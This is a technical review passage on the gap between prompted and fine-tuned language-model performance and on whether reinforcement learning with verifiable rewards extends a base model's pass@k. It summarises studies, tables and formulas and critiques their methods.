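Maltese is naturally scarce in pretraining data. Micallef and Borg (2025), in *MELABenchv1*, prompted 55 open models with 300 million to 15 billion parameters on 11 Maltese tasks. For nine of the tasks, they also fine-tuned models with 126 to 300 million parameters, using between 595 training examples (sentiment) and a million (translation). Without examples in the prompt, the prompted models did worse than every fine-tuned model on all of these tasks except sentiment, where some beat one of the three fine-tuned models. Adding one example to the prompt narrowed the gap. The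 best prompted models then nearly matched a fine-tuned model on sentiment and headline writing, but stayed well behind on most other tasks.

These are again different models with very unequal data, so the scores don't measure an elicitation gap. They do show that prompting can elicit little skill in a language when pretraining included little of it. Micallef and Borg conclude that earlier exposure to Maltese mattered more than any other factor they examined, including model size.

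### More labels, higher scores

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) varied the labelling budget for one base model, Llama-3 8B, on three language tasks recast as yes-or-no questions. Less reliable labels from a much smaller model cost a tenth as much as correct ones. Few-shot prompting scored 58%. Supervised fine-tuning scored 70% with about 650 of the less reliable labels and 87% with about 4,100 correct ones.

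The gap was 12 points at one budget and 29 at another, for the same model and prompt. Part of the 29 points probably comes from the prompt's arbitrary labels, "0" and "1". On HellaSwag, one of the three tasks, a Llama base model of the same size gets about 79% with full-text scoring, even with four endings to choose from.

Putting two examples in every prompt during fine-tuning raised accuracy at a fixed budget by up to 5 points over fine-tuning alone. On MMLU, 256 or 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out the 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge, but they brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter model's. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence that larger models need fewer examples.

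### Training every model before the test

If models differ in how familiar they are with a test, an evaluator can try to equalise the familiarity. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, did this by fine-tuning every model on the task before testing it. They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe adding instruction data to pretraining. To compare models that had used different amounts of computing, they fitted

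$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ the computing used in pretraining, $c_e$ the point at which scores start to rise above the chance level $r$, and $\epsilon$ noise. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computing.

The newer models' lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models for three epochs, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead fell to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the training, and some had scored at chance before it.

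As a check, they deliberately produced such a lead by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the task. The copies scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, and further training of both groups removed the difference. They also tested models on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge in two formats. Newer models had no significant lead when the program scored the full text of the answers, but a large one when models chose a letter. Memorising the questions would have helped in both formats, so the lead on MMLU probably comes from practice with lettered options.

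Familiarity may not fully explain the gap on GSM8K, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems can also teach a model some mathematics. The equal scores after training show that the older models could catch up, but they may still have lacked part of the skill beforehand.

### Test-time alignment

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, replace those large training sets with a single labelled example and the test questions themselves. Their procedure has two stages:

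1. In one-shot alignment, the model repeatedly answers one labelled question, 32 times per step, and reinforcement learning rewards the correct answers. This gets the model used to the task and the answer format.
2. In the voting stage, the model answers each test question 32 times and the program takes the most common answer as if it were correct. Reinforcement learning then rewards the answers that agree with it. No test labels enter this stage.

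Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and versions of it that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published scores, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by 27.07 points on average. After both stages, the lead nearly disappeared, and the base model scored higher than several of the fine-tuned versions. The pattern held for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and across MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench.

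DeepSeek's distilled models, which had learned from a much stronger model, kept a consistent lead. This is somewhat reassuring, because it shows that the procedure did not simply make every model score the same.

The most extreme numbers are for Llama-3.2-3B-NuminaQA, which has a published MATH-500 score of 0.6%, compared with 50.0% for its successor trained with reinforcement learning. After alignment, the two models scored 40.5% and 46.3%, so the successor's lead shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8. Of that change, 3.7 points come from the successor's lower score, perhaps because Wang and Heckel's tests used a different prompt and length limit from the published ones.

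The 27-point gap has a similar weakness, since it depends on one published score for the base model. Evaluators have measured scores from 49.6% to 72.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. A better prompt would probably have closed part of the gap without any training.

Wang and Heckel also used MIMIC-CDM, a test built from hospital records, in which the model reads a patient's history, examination, laboratory results and imaging reports and names one of four conditions. Such tests rarely come with training data, because doctors would have to label it. Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9% before alignment and 42.3% after. Always naming the same condition would score 25%, so before alignment the model probably often failed to name any of the four in a readable form. MedGemma-3-4B-it, which is already instruction-tuned, rose from 69.4% to 86%. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models reached about the level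 of human doctors, in a version of the test where the model gets all the findings at once and doesn't have to decide which examinations to order.

### Does alignment reveal skill or train it?

If alignment only familiarised a model with the test, the aligned score would be a valid lower bound on the skill the model already had. In support of that premise, Wang and Heckel aligned models on 250 of the MATH-500 questions, tested them on the other 250, and found almost the same accuracy on both halves. This rules out overfitting to the practised questions, but the models may still have learned a general skill from the first half that carried over to the second.

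The check also covers only MATH-500. The voting stage runs for 300 steps with four questions each, or 1,200 questions in total, counting repeats. That is 20 passes through the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, but two or three through MATH-500, so repetition might have contributed more to the AIME scores than to the MATH-500 scores.

The best argument that the model already had the skill is that training adds little correct information from outside. A model can't learn competition mathematics from one label, and all the other targets are its own answers. Training on those answers can still change how reliable the model is. Because the target is the most common answer, single answers become more accurate on problems where that answer is correct and less accurate where it is wrong. The voting stage therefore mostly brings the accuracy of a single answer closer to that of a vote. An evaluator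 could measure much of this effect without training, by taking the most common answer among the model's samples, given a prompt that yields readable answers.

An experiment that tested the stages separately shows how the reward can go wrong. After the voting stage without the labelled examples, Qwen2.5-1.5B diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers on the clinical test and scored 25.0%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was competent on MATH-500 from the start, and there each stage helped by itself, though voting helped more.

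So alignment probably adds few facts or methods, but it does more than teach the model the answer format. The aligned score is a lower bound on what the model can do with light training and access to the test questions, and the original weights may score lower with one answer per question. The aligned score may also partly reflect memorisation, since training that rewards Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most common answer may make it recall more of the MATH-500 problems it has memorised. The Llama and clinical results are harder to explain by memorisation.

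Supervised fine-tuning is a less stable measure. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, its MATH-500 accuracy varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Changing the single example used in their own alignment procedure changed accuracy by less than one point. Alignment was also faster in a test with a small Qwen3 model on GSM8K, taking 6.6 times as long as plain evaluation, compared with 32 times for supervised fine-tuning. However, it only works on tasks where correct answers match one another, which excludes most programming.

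### How few parameters close the gap

Another way to limit what training can teach is to limit how much of the model it can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained only a small, randomly chosen set of parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share recovered followed a logistic curve as the number of trained parameters rose, across several task types and model families.

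Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, go further with a method called TinyLoRA. To each large weight matrix $W$ in the network, it adds an update

$$\Delta W = U\,\Sigma\,M\,V^\top, \qquad M = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a decomposition of $W$ into its strongest directions, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many matrices can share. With 13 of these numbers, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, and with 120 it reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained on demonstrations has to absorb every detail of their wording, while a model trained on rewards learns only what matters for the answer.

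At 16 bits each, 13 parameters hold 208 bits, about as much as 26 letters of plain text. That is too little to teach a model arithmetic, so the skill must already have been there. It is less clear how much of the 15-point gain required training. In another of the paper's comparisons, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 91.8% after 13 parameters are trained. A different prompt or test set-up may therefore account for most of the 15-point gain.

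That model was already instruction-tuned. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is a base model, Morris and colleagues report averages over six mathematics tests:

| Trained parameters | Average score | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.2 | – |
| 196 | 43.7 | 29% |
| 392 | 52.8 | 70% |
| 6,272 | 52.9 | 70% |
| 100,352 | 55.0 | 80% |
| all 7.6 billion | 59.5 | 100% |

The instruction-tuned model recovered 87% of its gain at 196 parameters. The base model needed a larger change, perhaps because it still had to learn the answer format. The first and last rows come from another team's evaluation, so the percentages are approximate.

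Closing the gap by training only a few parameters is stronger evidence that the base model already had the skill than a small gap is. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that a skill a model has but doesn't show and a skill it lacks can start from the same zero-shot score, and that accuracy after training doesn't distinguish them either. *Bits That Count* instead measures how much information a model learns in training that carries over to new cases. Bringing out an existing skill took orders of magnitude less of this information than teaching a new one to the same level, in many cases only a few bits from a single example. By this standard, a gap that closes with 13 parameters or one labelled problem was mostly a failure of the prompt. At 16 bits each, 100,000 parameters can hold 200 kilobytes, so if closing the gap takes that many, training could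 have taught the model a good deal.

### Best-of-n against fine-tuning in theory

Best-of-n sampling can sometimes beat fine-tuning with the same number of labels. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2026) works out when this happens for a simplified language model that reads a string of bits and writes $T$ more. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on $n$ correct responses to predict each next bit. Best-of-n trains a scorer on $n$ of the base model's own responses, each marked right or wrong, then uses it to pick among new responses.

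Suppose the correct rule is among those the model can learn, the demonstrations follow it exactly, and only the last bit counts. The expected errors are then at most of the order of

$$\text{fine-tuning: } \frac{d \log T}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{best-of-}n\text{: } \frac{d\,T \log n}{-n\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $d$ measures how flexible the class of learnable rules is, and $\alpha$ is the lowest chance, over all questions, that one base response is correct. Response length barely affects fine-tuning, but it can multiply the error of best-of-n, because the scorer must learn what a long chain of steps led to from right and wrong marks alone. A low $\alpha$ also increases the error of best-of-n through the factor $1/(-\log(1-\alpha))$, which is about 1.4 if half the base responses are right and about 100 if one in a hundred is.

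Best-of-n can outperform fine-tuning when the model cannot learn the correct rule exactly. Fine-tuning may then score zero even though some learnable rule gets every final bit right. This is because fine-tuning weights all the bits equally, though only the last one counts, and trains the model on correct earlier bits, while at test time the model has to continue from its own. Best-of-n still scores above zero as long as the base model sometimes succeeds. Best-of-n can also learn faster when the rule is learnable but the demonstrations reach the right answer through different steps.

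Real models are very different from bit strings, and the theory does not cover reinforcement learning or a selector with access to the correct answers. Still, it suggests that fine-tuning should improve most over sampling on tasks with long responses that the model can imitate. If the model cannot imitate the demonstrations, sampling could score higher than fine-tuning, which would make the gap negative.

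### A fine-tuned score is no ceiling

The fine-tuned score, used so far as the top of the gap, is also a lower bound, since a different dataset, prompt or learning rate might give a higher score. It can even fall below the prompted score. *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 33.5% to 3.7%.

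In 2024, researchers had OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo choose chess moves from positions in recorded games. Some prompts gave the whole game so far as one block of standard notation, and others split it into alternating chat messages, one per move. Among prompts that nearly always produced something in the form of a move, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to over 25% before any further training.

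The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of the model on good moves in each format. The copies trained on single blocks played similarly regardless of the instructions around the game, while those trained on separate messages kept making more illegal moves. An evaluator who happened to choose the chat format would have seen fine-tuning improve the model and still underestimated its chess ability. All the fine-tuned copies made illegal moves more often than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related text-completion model, which made them at most about 0.25% of the time without extra training.

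The experiment covers one game and one model that was already tuned for chat, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service updates the weights. More data or longer training might have removed the difference between the formats. An evaluator who stops at one training run faces the same uncertainty, because a disappointing score could mean either that the model has reached its limit or that the training was too weak. Fine-tuning gives evaluators more elicitation procedures to try, but they may not have tried the best one, so $F-P$ is at best a lower bound on the elicitation gap.

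### Where the gap is large

The table lists the gaps for which the same model has a score before and after training. Scores are percentages, except in the formal languages row, which gives AUC times 100.

| Task | Model | Before | After | Gap | Training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B-NuminaQA | 0.6 | 40.5 | 39.9 | one labelled problem, then votes | Wang and Heckel |
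| Yes-or-no language tasks | Llama-3 8B | 58 (few-shot) | 87 | 29 | supervised, about 4,100 correct labels | Mallen and Belrose |
| Yes-or-no language tasks | Llama-3 8B | 58 (few-shot) | 70 | 12 | supervised, about 650 cheap labels | Mallen and Belrose |
| Formal languages | 18 models, 0.5B–13B | 59–78 (up to 32 strings) | over 99 | 21–40 | supervised, about 512 strings | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Six mathematics tests | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 59.5 | 22.3 | RLVR, all parameters | Morris and colleagues |
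| Clinical diagnosis | Gemma-3-1B | 21.9 | 42.3 | 20.4 | four labelled cases, then votes | Wang and Heckel |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76 | 91 | 15 | RLVR, 13 parameters | Morris and colleagues |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 59.0 (one example) | 73.6 | 14.6 | RLVR, 1,209 problems | Wang and colleagues |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5 | 3.7 | −29.8 | supervised | *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds* |

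A poor starting prompt is the best sign of a large gap, and gaps of this kind are also the easiest to close. In the largest gap in the table, the model scored almost zero at first and needed only one labelled problem and its own votes to reach 40%. Before fine-tuning, an evaluator should therefore check for a score near or below chance, a high share of unreadable answers, or labels that mean nothing to the model.

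Prompting fell well behind fine-tuning on Maltese, invented grammars and rarely used tokens, all of which appear rarely or never in pretraining data. In the grammar experiments, fine-tuning's lead grew with the number of examples. A better prompt is unlikely to help much in such cases, because most of the gap is skill that fine-tuning adds. The same is true when the fine-tuning data come from a stronger model.

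Older base models gained more from training on a test's task than newer ones, whose pretraining more often included similar material. Size probably matters too, since larger models needed fewer labels in Mallen and Belrose's experiments and fewer trained parameters in Morris and colleagues' experiments. Modest fine-tuning should therefore bring out more of what a large model can do. Neither result shows whether the gap itself is smaller for large models, and none of the open models in these comparisons had more than 70 billion parameters.

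## Whether large-sample scores mark a ceiling for reinforcement learning

Because a fine-tuned score does not cap a model's skill, some researchers have looked for a ceiling in the base model's own samples. They argue that RLVR can only make existing solutions more frequent, since it rewards correct answers that the model produced. On this view, if a base model given hundreds of tries per problem solves as many problems as its RLVR-trained successor, training added no new skill, and the base model's pass@k is the most this kind of training could achieve.

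To illustrate this argument, suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 2% of its attempts. After training, it solves 80 of them in 60% of its attempts and never solves the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 2% to 48%. With 256 attempts, the base model solves 99% of the problems and the trained model 80%, so the two pass@k curves cross. Training seems to have made the model more reliable on most problems but removed its ability to solve the rest. But if the base model solved those 20 problems only by lucky guesses, training removed no real ability.

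### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossings in many models. For mathematics, they compared five base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (four from the Qwen2.5 family and Llama 3.1 8B) with versions that other teams had trained using RLVR. They drew up to 128 answers per problem on MATH-500, GSM8K and Minerva, and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. They also tested two pairs of models on programming and one pair on mathematics with images, but the starting models in these three pairs were already tuned.

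The trained models scored higher with one answer per problem, but the base models caught up and then passed them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 answers per problem. Models trained with DAPO and Oat-Zero, two RLVR recipes known for strong AIME results, led by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 with few answers per problem, but the base models overtook them too as the number of answers grew.

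Lists of solved problems, unlike totals, show whether the trained model solved any that the starting model did not. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved. That problem contradicts a strict ceiling, although the starting model might have solved it with more attempts.

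Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using 2,000 olympiad problems from the Omni-MATH dataset. The table tracks one run with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that compares several answers to the same question.

| Training steps | Training problems, k = 1 | k = 256 | Held-out problems, k = 1 | k = 256 | MATH-500, k = 1 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
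| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Single-answer accuracy kept rising during training, while pass@256 fell by about 5 points on the 821 held-out problems. Early in training, though, the base model had no clear advantage at pass@256. When Yue and colleagues compared GRPO with five other algorithms, all six trained models slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on MATH-500, and three also matched or slightly exceeded it on the held-out problems.

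Yue and colleagues nevertheless treat the base model's pass@256 as an upper limit and measure how far each algorithm falls short of it. On the held-out problems, the trained models' single-answer scores were 41 to 45 points below that limit. They conclude that current algorithms are far from fully using what the base model can already do.

Distillation was the exception. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k tested. This would be expected if the stronger model it learned from supplied methods that the base model rarely or never produced.

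### How even the comparison was

Each base model and its RLVR-trained counterpart received the same prompt without examples, the same temperature of 0.6 and the same number of samples. The prompt was usually the one used in RLVR training, so it suited the trained model better. The base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical answers, which probably exaggerates the gain from training at k = 1. The mismatch strengthens the finding at large k, because the base models scored higher there even with a prompt that suited them less.

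Using the same temperature also affects the two models differently. RLVR tends to make a model's answers less varied, which hurts pass@k when k is large. Yue and colleagues therefore raised the trained model's temperature until its tokens were about as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k, so lost variety explains only part of why the two models' pass@k curves cross.

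The evidence that the base model already contains the trained model's solutions is weaker. Yue and colleagues took 16 of the trained model's answers to each of two AIME problems and computed their perplexity under the base model, which measures how improbable the tokens are on average. The perplexities were similar to those of the base model's own more probable answers. But small differences per token compound over a long solution. If two 1,000-token texts have perplexities of 1.20 and 1.25, the first is more than $10^{17}$ times as probable as the second.

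### Following individual questions

In *Reachability Is Not Realization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the Li and colleagues who described Bilibili's model) tracked which questions each model answered before and after training. They call a question "realized" if the model answers it correctly in normal use and "reachable" if at least one of a fixed number of samples is correct. They compared two base models with their RLVR-trained successors on 300 questions from each of two mathematics sets, GSM8K and DART-Math, with 200 samples per question. Both models in each pair had matching prompts on DART-Math, and the temperature was 0.8.

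In these four comparisons, training produced between 11 and 68 newly realized answers. Every one of those questions was already reachable for the base model. The trained models also lost between 6 and 24 answers that the base models had given. The DART-Math results were:

| Model pair | Realized before | Realized after | Reachable before | Reachable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and its DAPO version | 55.0% | 69.7% | 96.0% | 82.7% |
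| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its SimpleRL version | 68.3% | 80.3% | 94.0% | 93.3% |

The DAPO model gained 14.7 points in normal use, but its share of reachable questions fell by 13.3 points, or 40 questions. Doubling the samples to 400 on half of the questions left the trained model's reachable share at 85.3% and raised the base model's from 95.3% to 96.0%.

The loss is better evidence than the absence of new solutions, because Li and colleagues had few unsolved questions on which training could have shown a gain. Qwen2.5-32B had already solved 96% of the 300 DART-Math questions, leaving only 12, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B had 18 left.

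Training mostly helped with answers the base model already gave often. The trained models correctly answered 85% to 92% of the questions that the base model had missed but got right in more than 35% of its samples. Part of this improvement came from the prompt. In a separate check on questions that the base model could solve but had missed, a trained model using its own prompt got 46.4% right on GSM8K and 28.2% on DART-Math. With the base model's prompt, it got 19.2% and 14.1%.

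As in Yue and colleagues' distillation result, the type of training mattered. Li and colleagues tested four related versions of an OLMo model on 150 DART-Math questions with 64 samples each:

| Version | Realized | Reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 12.7% | 74.0% |
| RLVR on mathematics | 25.3% | 60.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning | 67.3% | 85.3% |

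Both versions with supervised fine-tuning could reach more questions than the base model, while the version with RLVR alone could reach fewer.

### Counting only valid reasoning

A base model that solves a problem only after many samples may have guessed the answer, especially on the AIME, where uniform guessing with 1,024 tries per problem would solve 64% of the test.

To test this objection, Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand. On GSM8K, they examined the problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base and trained models had each solved 25 such problems. The base model gave at least one valid solution to 24 of them, and the trained model to 23. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without working, which left 18. The base model solved seven of these, but only rarely. It gave a valid solution to five, and one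 more was ambiguous. The trained model gave valid solutions to four of the six it rarely solved.

So some of the base model's rare successes on the AIME are real, but the check covers only a handful of problems, and it is not always clear whether a solution is valid. Yue and colleagues print two solutions as examples of the base model's correct reasoning. In one, about residents who own four kinds of item, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then treats 437 + 468 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is correct. The equation is sound, so whether the solution counts as valid depends on how strictly the reader judges the arithmetic.

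Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this check on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought), counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K answers has both a correct result and valid reasoning. A language model judged each solution several times, and Wen and colleagues inspected doubtful cases by hand. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained with DAPO, using up to 1,024 samples per problem.

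Under ordinary pass@k, Wen and colleagues found, as Yue and colleagues had, that the base model overtook the trained model at large k. When they also required valid reasoning, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Its lead was larger on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data were collected. The base model still caught up on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues note that Minerva includes many physics problems with free-form answers, whereas the DAPO training data consisted of math problems with whole-number answers.

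The result depends on the judge, which can raise the base model's score by accepting invalid reasoning or lower it by rejecting a rare valid solution. If a base model guesses the right answer to a problem ten times, always with invalid reasoning, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of such solutions, there is about a 40% chance that it accepts at least one. Wen and colleagues report results for strict, majority and lenient rules, but those rules can't remove a consistent bias against one model's writing style.

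Programming tests largely avoid the problem, since a guess seldom passes a test suite. Wen and colleagues found that an RLVR-trained model, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, stayed ahead of its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench with up to 1,024 samples. Another, Skywork-OR1, also kept a lead, which came entirely from medium and hard problems. Both started from DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, so these results show that RLVR can extend what sampling finds from a tuned model, but they don't show whether it can do the same for a base model.

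### Problems just out of reach

Nobody outside the developer knows which problems a public model's pretraining covered. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by training models with 100 million parameters on generated word problems. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. A solution counted only if every step and the final answer were correct, which rules out most lucky answers.

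The team then ran GRPO on problems in different difficulty ranges. On problems with up to 10 operations, it raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. Pretraining had already used the same layout and style of solution, so these gains are unlikely to come from familiarity with the answer format.

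Why the difficulty of the training problems matters follows from how GRPO assigns credit. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out the argument. The model gives $G$ answers to a problem, each with a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The weight of answer $i$ in the update is essentially

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

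where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If all the answers are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. The same happens if all are correct. With success rate $p$, the chance of a useful group is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

For $G = 8$ and $p = 1\%$, that is 7.7%.

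Training on easier problems can improve performance on harder ones, as a hypothetical example shows. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.7, it solves a 12-step problem 1.4% of the time and a 20-step problem 0.08% of the time. In groups of eight attempts, about 11% will contain a correct answer to the 12-step problem, and fewer than 1% will contain one to the 20-step problem. If training on 12-step problems raises accuracy per step to 0.95, the model will solve the 20-step problem 36% of the time in a single attempt. Before training, it would have solved that problem only about 10% of the time even with 128 attempts.

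The model could already perform every step in this example, so one could say that training only sharpened existing skills. One could also say that solving 20-step problems is a new skill, because a realistic number of samples could not have produced a solution. Much of the dispute is about which description to use.

### Help from a teacher

Cai and colleagues designed a curriculum to get past the problem of groups in which every answer fails. Each of its three rounds has three steps:

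1. The model answers every training problem 256 times, which shows how hard each one is for it.
2. Supervised fine-tuning uses 20 to 43 worked solutions from a teacher model, for problems that the model solved rarely or not at all.
3. GRPO trains the model on a range of problems suited to its current level.

Five models, most of them already tuned, were trained with this curriculum and tested on MATH-500 and the AIME of 2024 and 2025. The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Before training, there were 538 cases across the five models in which a model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. After training with the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but no longer solved 38 others that they had solved before, for a net gain of 188.

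Training also used the teacher's solutions, so this result does not come from reinforcement learning alone. It is also unclear how many of the 226 problems were beyond the models' skill before training. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B initially scored only 15.2% on MATH-500 with one answer per problem, yet Wen and colleagues used the same model to judge solutions to AIME problems. Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.7%, about half of what Yue and colleagues measured. Truncated or unreadable answers could explain such low scores, and the teacher's solutions all end with a boxed answer. This is hard to check because Cai and colleagues give neither a temperature nor a limit on output length.

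The count for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also looks wrong. The total of 538 includes 86 problems that the model left unsolved before training, but its benchmark scores imply only 53. We also don't know how many of the 226 problems the untrained models would have solved in a second set of 256 answers.

### An agent that searches

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the results for mathematics also hold for models that use tools. The agent could search a small collection of paragraphs up to five times before answering. The hardest questions required searches in sequence. For example, the agent had to find out who directed a film before it could look up the director's nationality.

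They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, either by GRPO or by supervised fine-tuning on expert search records. All three versions used the same instructions, a temperature of 0.7 and 64 attempts per question. The table gives pass@k on 100 questions that need sequential searches:

| Version | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 36.3 | 53.5 | 67.5 | 77 |
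| Reinforcement learning | 33.5 | 54.1 | 69.0 | 81 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27.4 | 48.9 | 64.1 | 73 |

Here the curves cross in the opposite direction, with the model trained by reinforcement learning behind at k = 1 and ahead at k = 64. It solved five questions that the starting model had failed in all 64 attempts, and failed one that the starting model had solved. This difference is small, and a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time if training had no effect on which questions a model solves. A checkpoint from 150 steps earlier solved 78 of the questions, compared with 81 for the later model.

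Zhai and colleagues kept the temperature fixed. Reinforcement learning usually reduces the variety of a model's samples, so this is more likely to have hidden a gain at k = 64 than to have created one. On 100 mathematics problems not used in training, each model solved 84, including three that the other missed.

Zhai and colleagues' explanation partly resembles Yue and colleagues', in that they describe training as reweighting strategies the model already had. The trained agent's searches resembled the starting model's, and its advantage came mostly from making better use of what it found. When questions need several steps, this reweighting can apparently let the agent solve some within 64 attempts that the starting model could not.

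### Before any supervised tuning

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints along the way. Reinforcement learning on the checkpoint at only 4 billion tokens raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 also rose substantially. When they applied supervised fine-tuning first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They therefore attribute the drop in pass@32 to supervised fine-tuning.

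In this comparison, the untrained checkpoints had eight worked examples in their prompts, the best number for them, and the trained models had none. That is reasonable if the aim is to give each model a prompt it can use, but some of the gain may still come from the format, which the reward also encouraged. Training failed with certain random seeds for some of the earliest checkpoints, and the reported results exclude those runs.

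The largest k was also only 32. The curves in Yue and colleagues' study crossed at tens or hundreds of samples, so a lead at 32 might disappear at larger k. Their mathematics models showed narrowing even though they had no separate supervised fine-tuning stage before RLVR. Instruction data in Qwen's pretraining may have had a similar effect to fine-tuning, but that explanation is untested.

Longer training is another proposed explanation. Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that prolonged, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves. In Yue and colleagues' run, pass@256 fell as training continued, so more training steps are not enough on their own. The variety of the training tasks and the controls on the update probably matter too.

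### Why the results differ

Training has little room to extend a model's range on a test where the base model can already solve nearly every problem given enough samples. This applies to MATH-500, DART-Math and the easier problems in Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiment. The clearest signs of extension come from tests where the starting model still failed many problems, such as hard programming tasks or word problems with more steps than pretraining covered.

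Pretraining can also cover too little for reinforcement learning to work. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, reinforcement learning taught models to solve problems set in an unfamiliar context only if simple problems from that context made up about 1% or more of the pretraining data. With 0.1% or none, it failed. Bansal and colleagues found that adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text increased the gains from reinforcement learning on MATH much more than quadrupling the model's size did.

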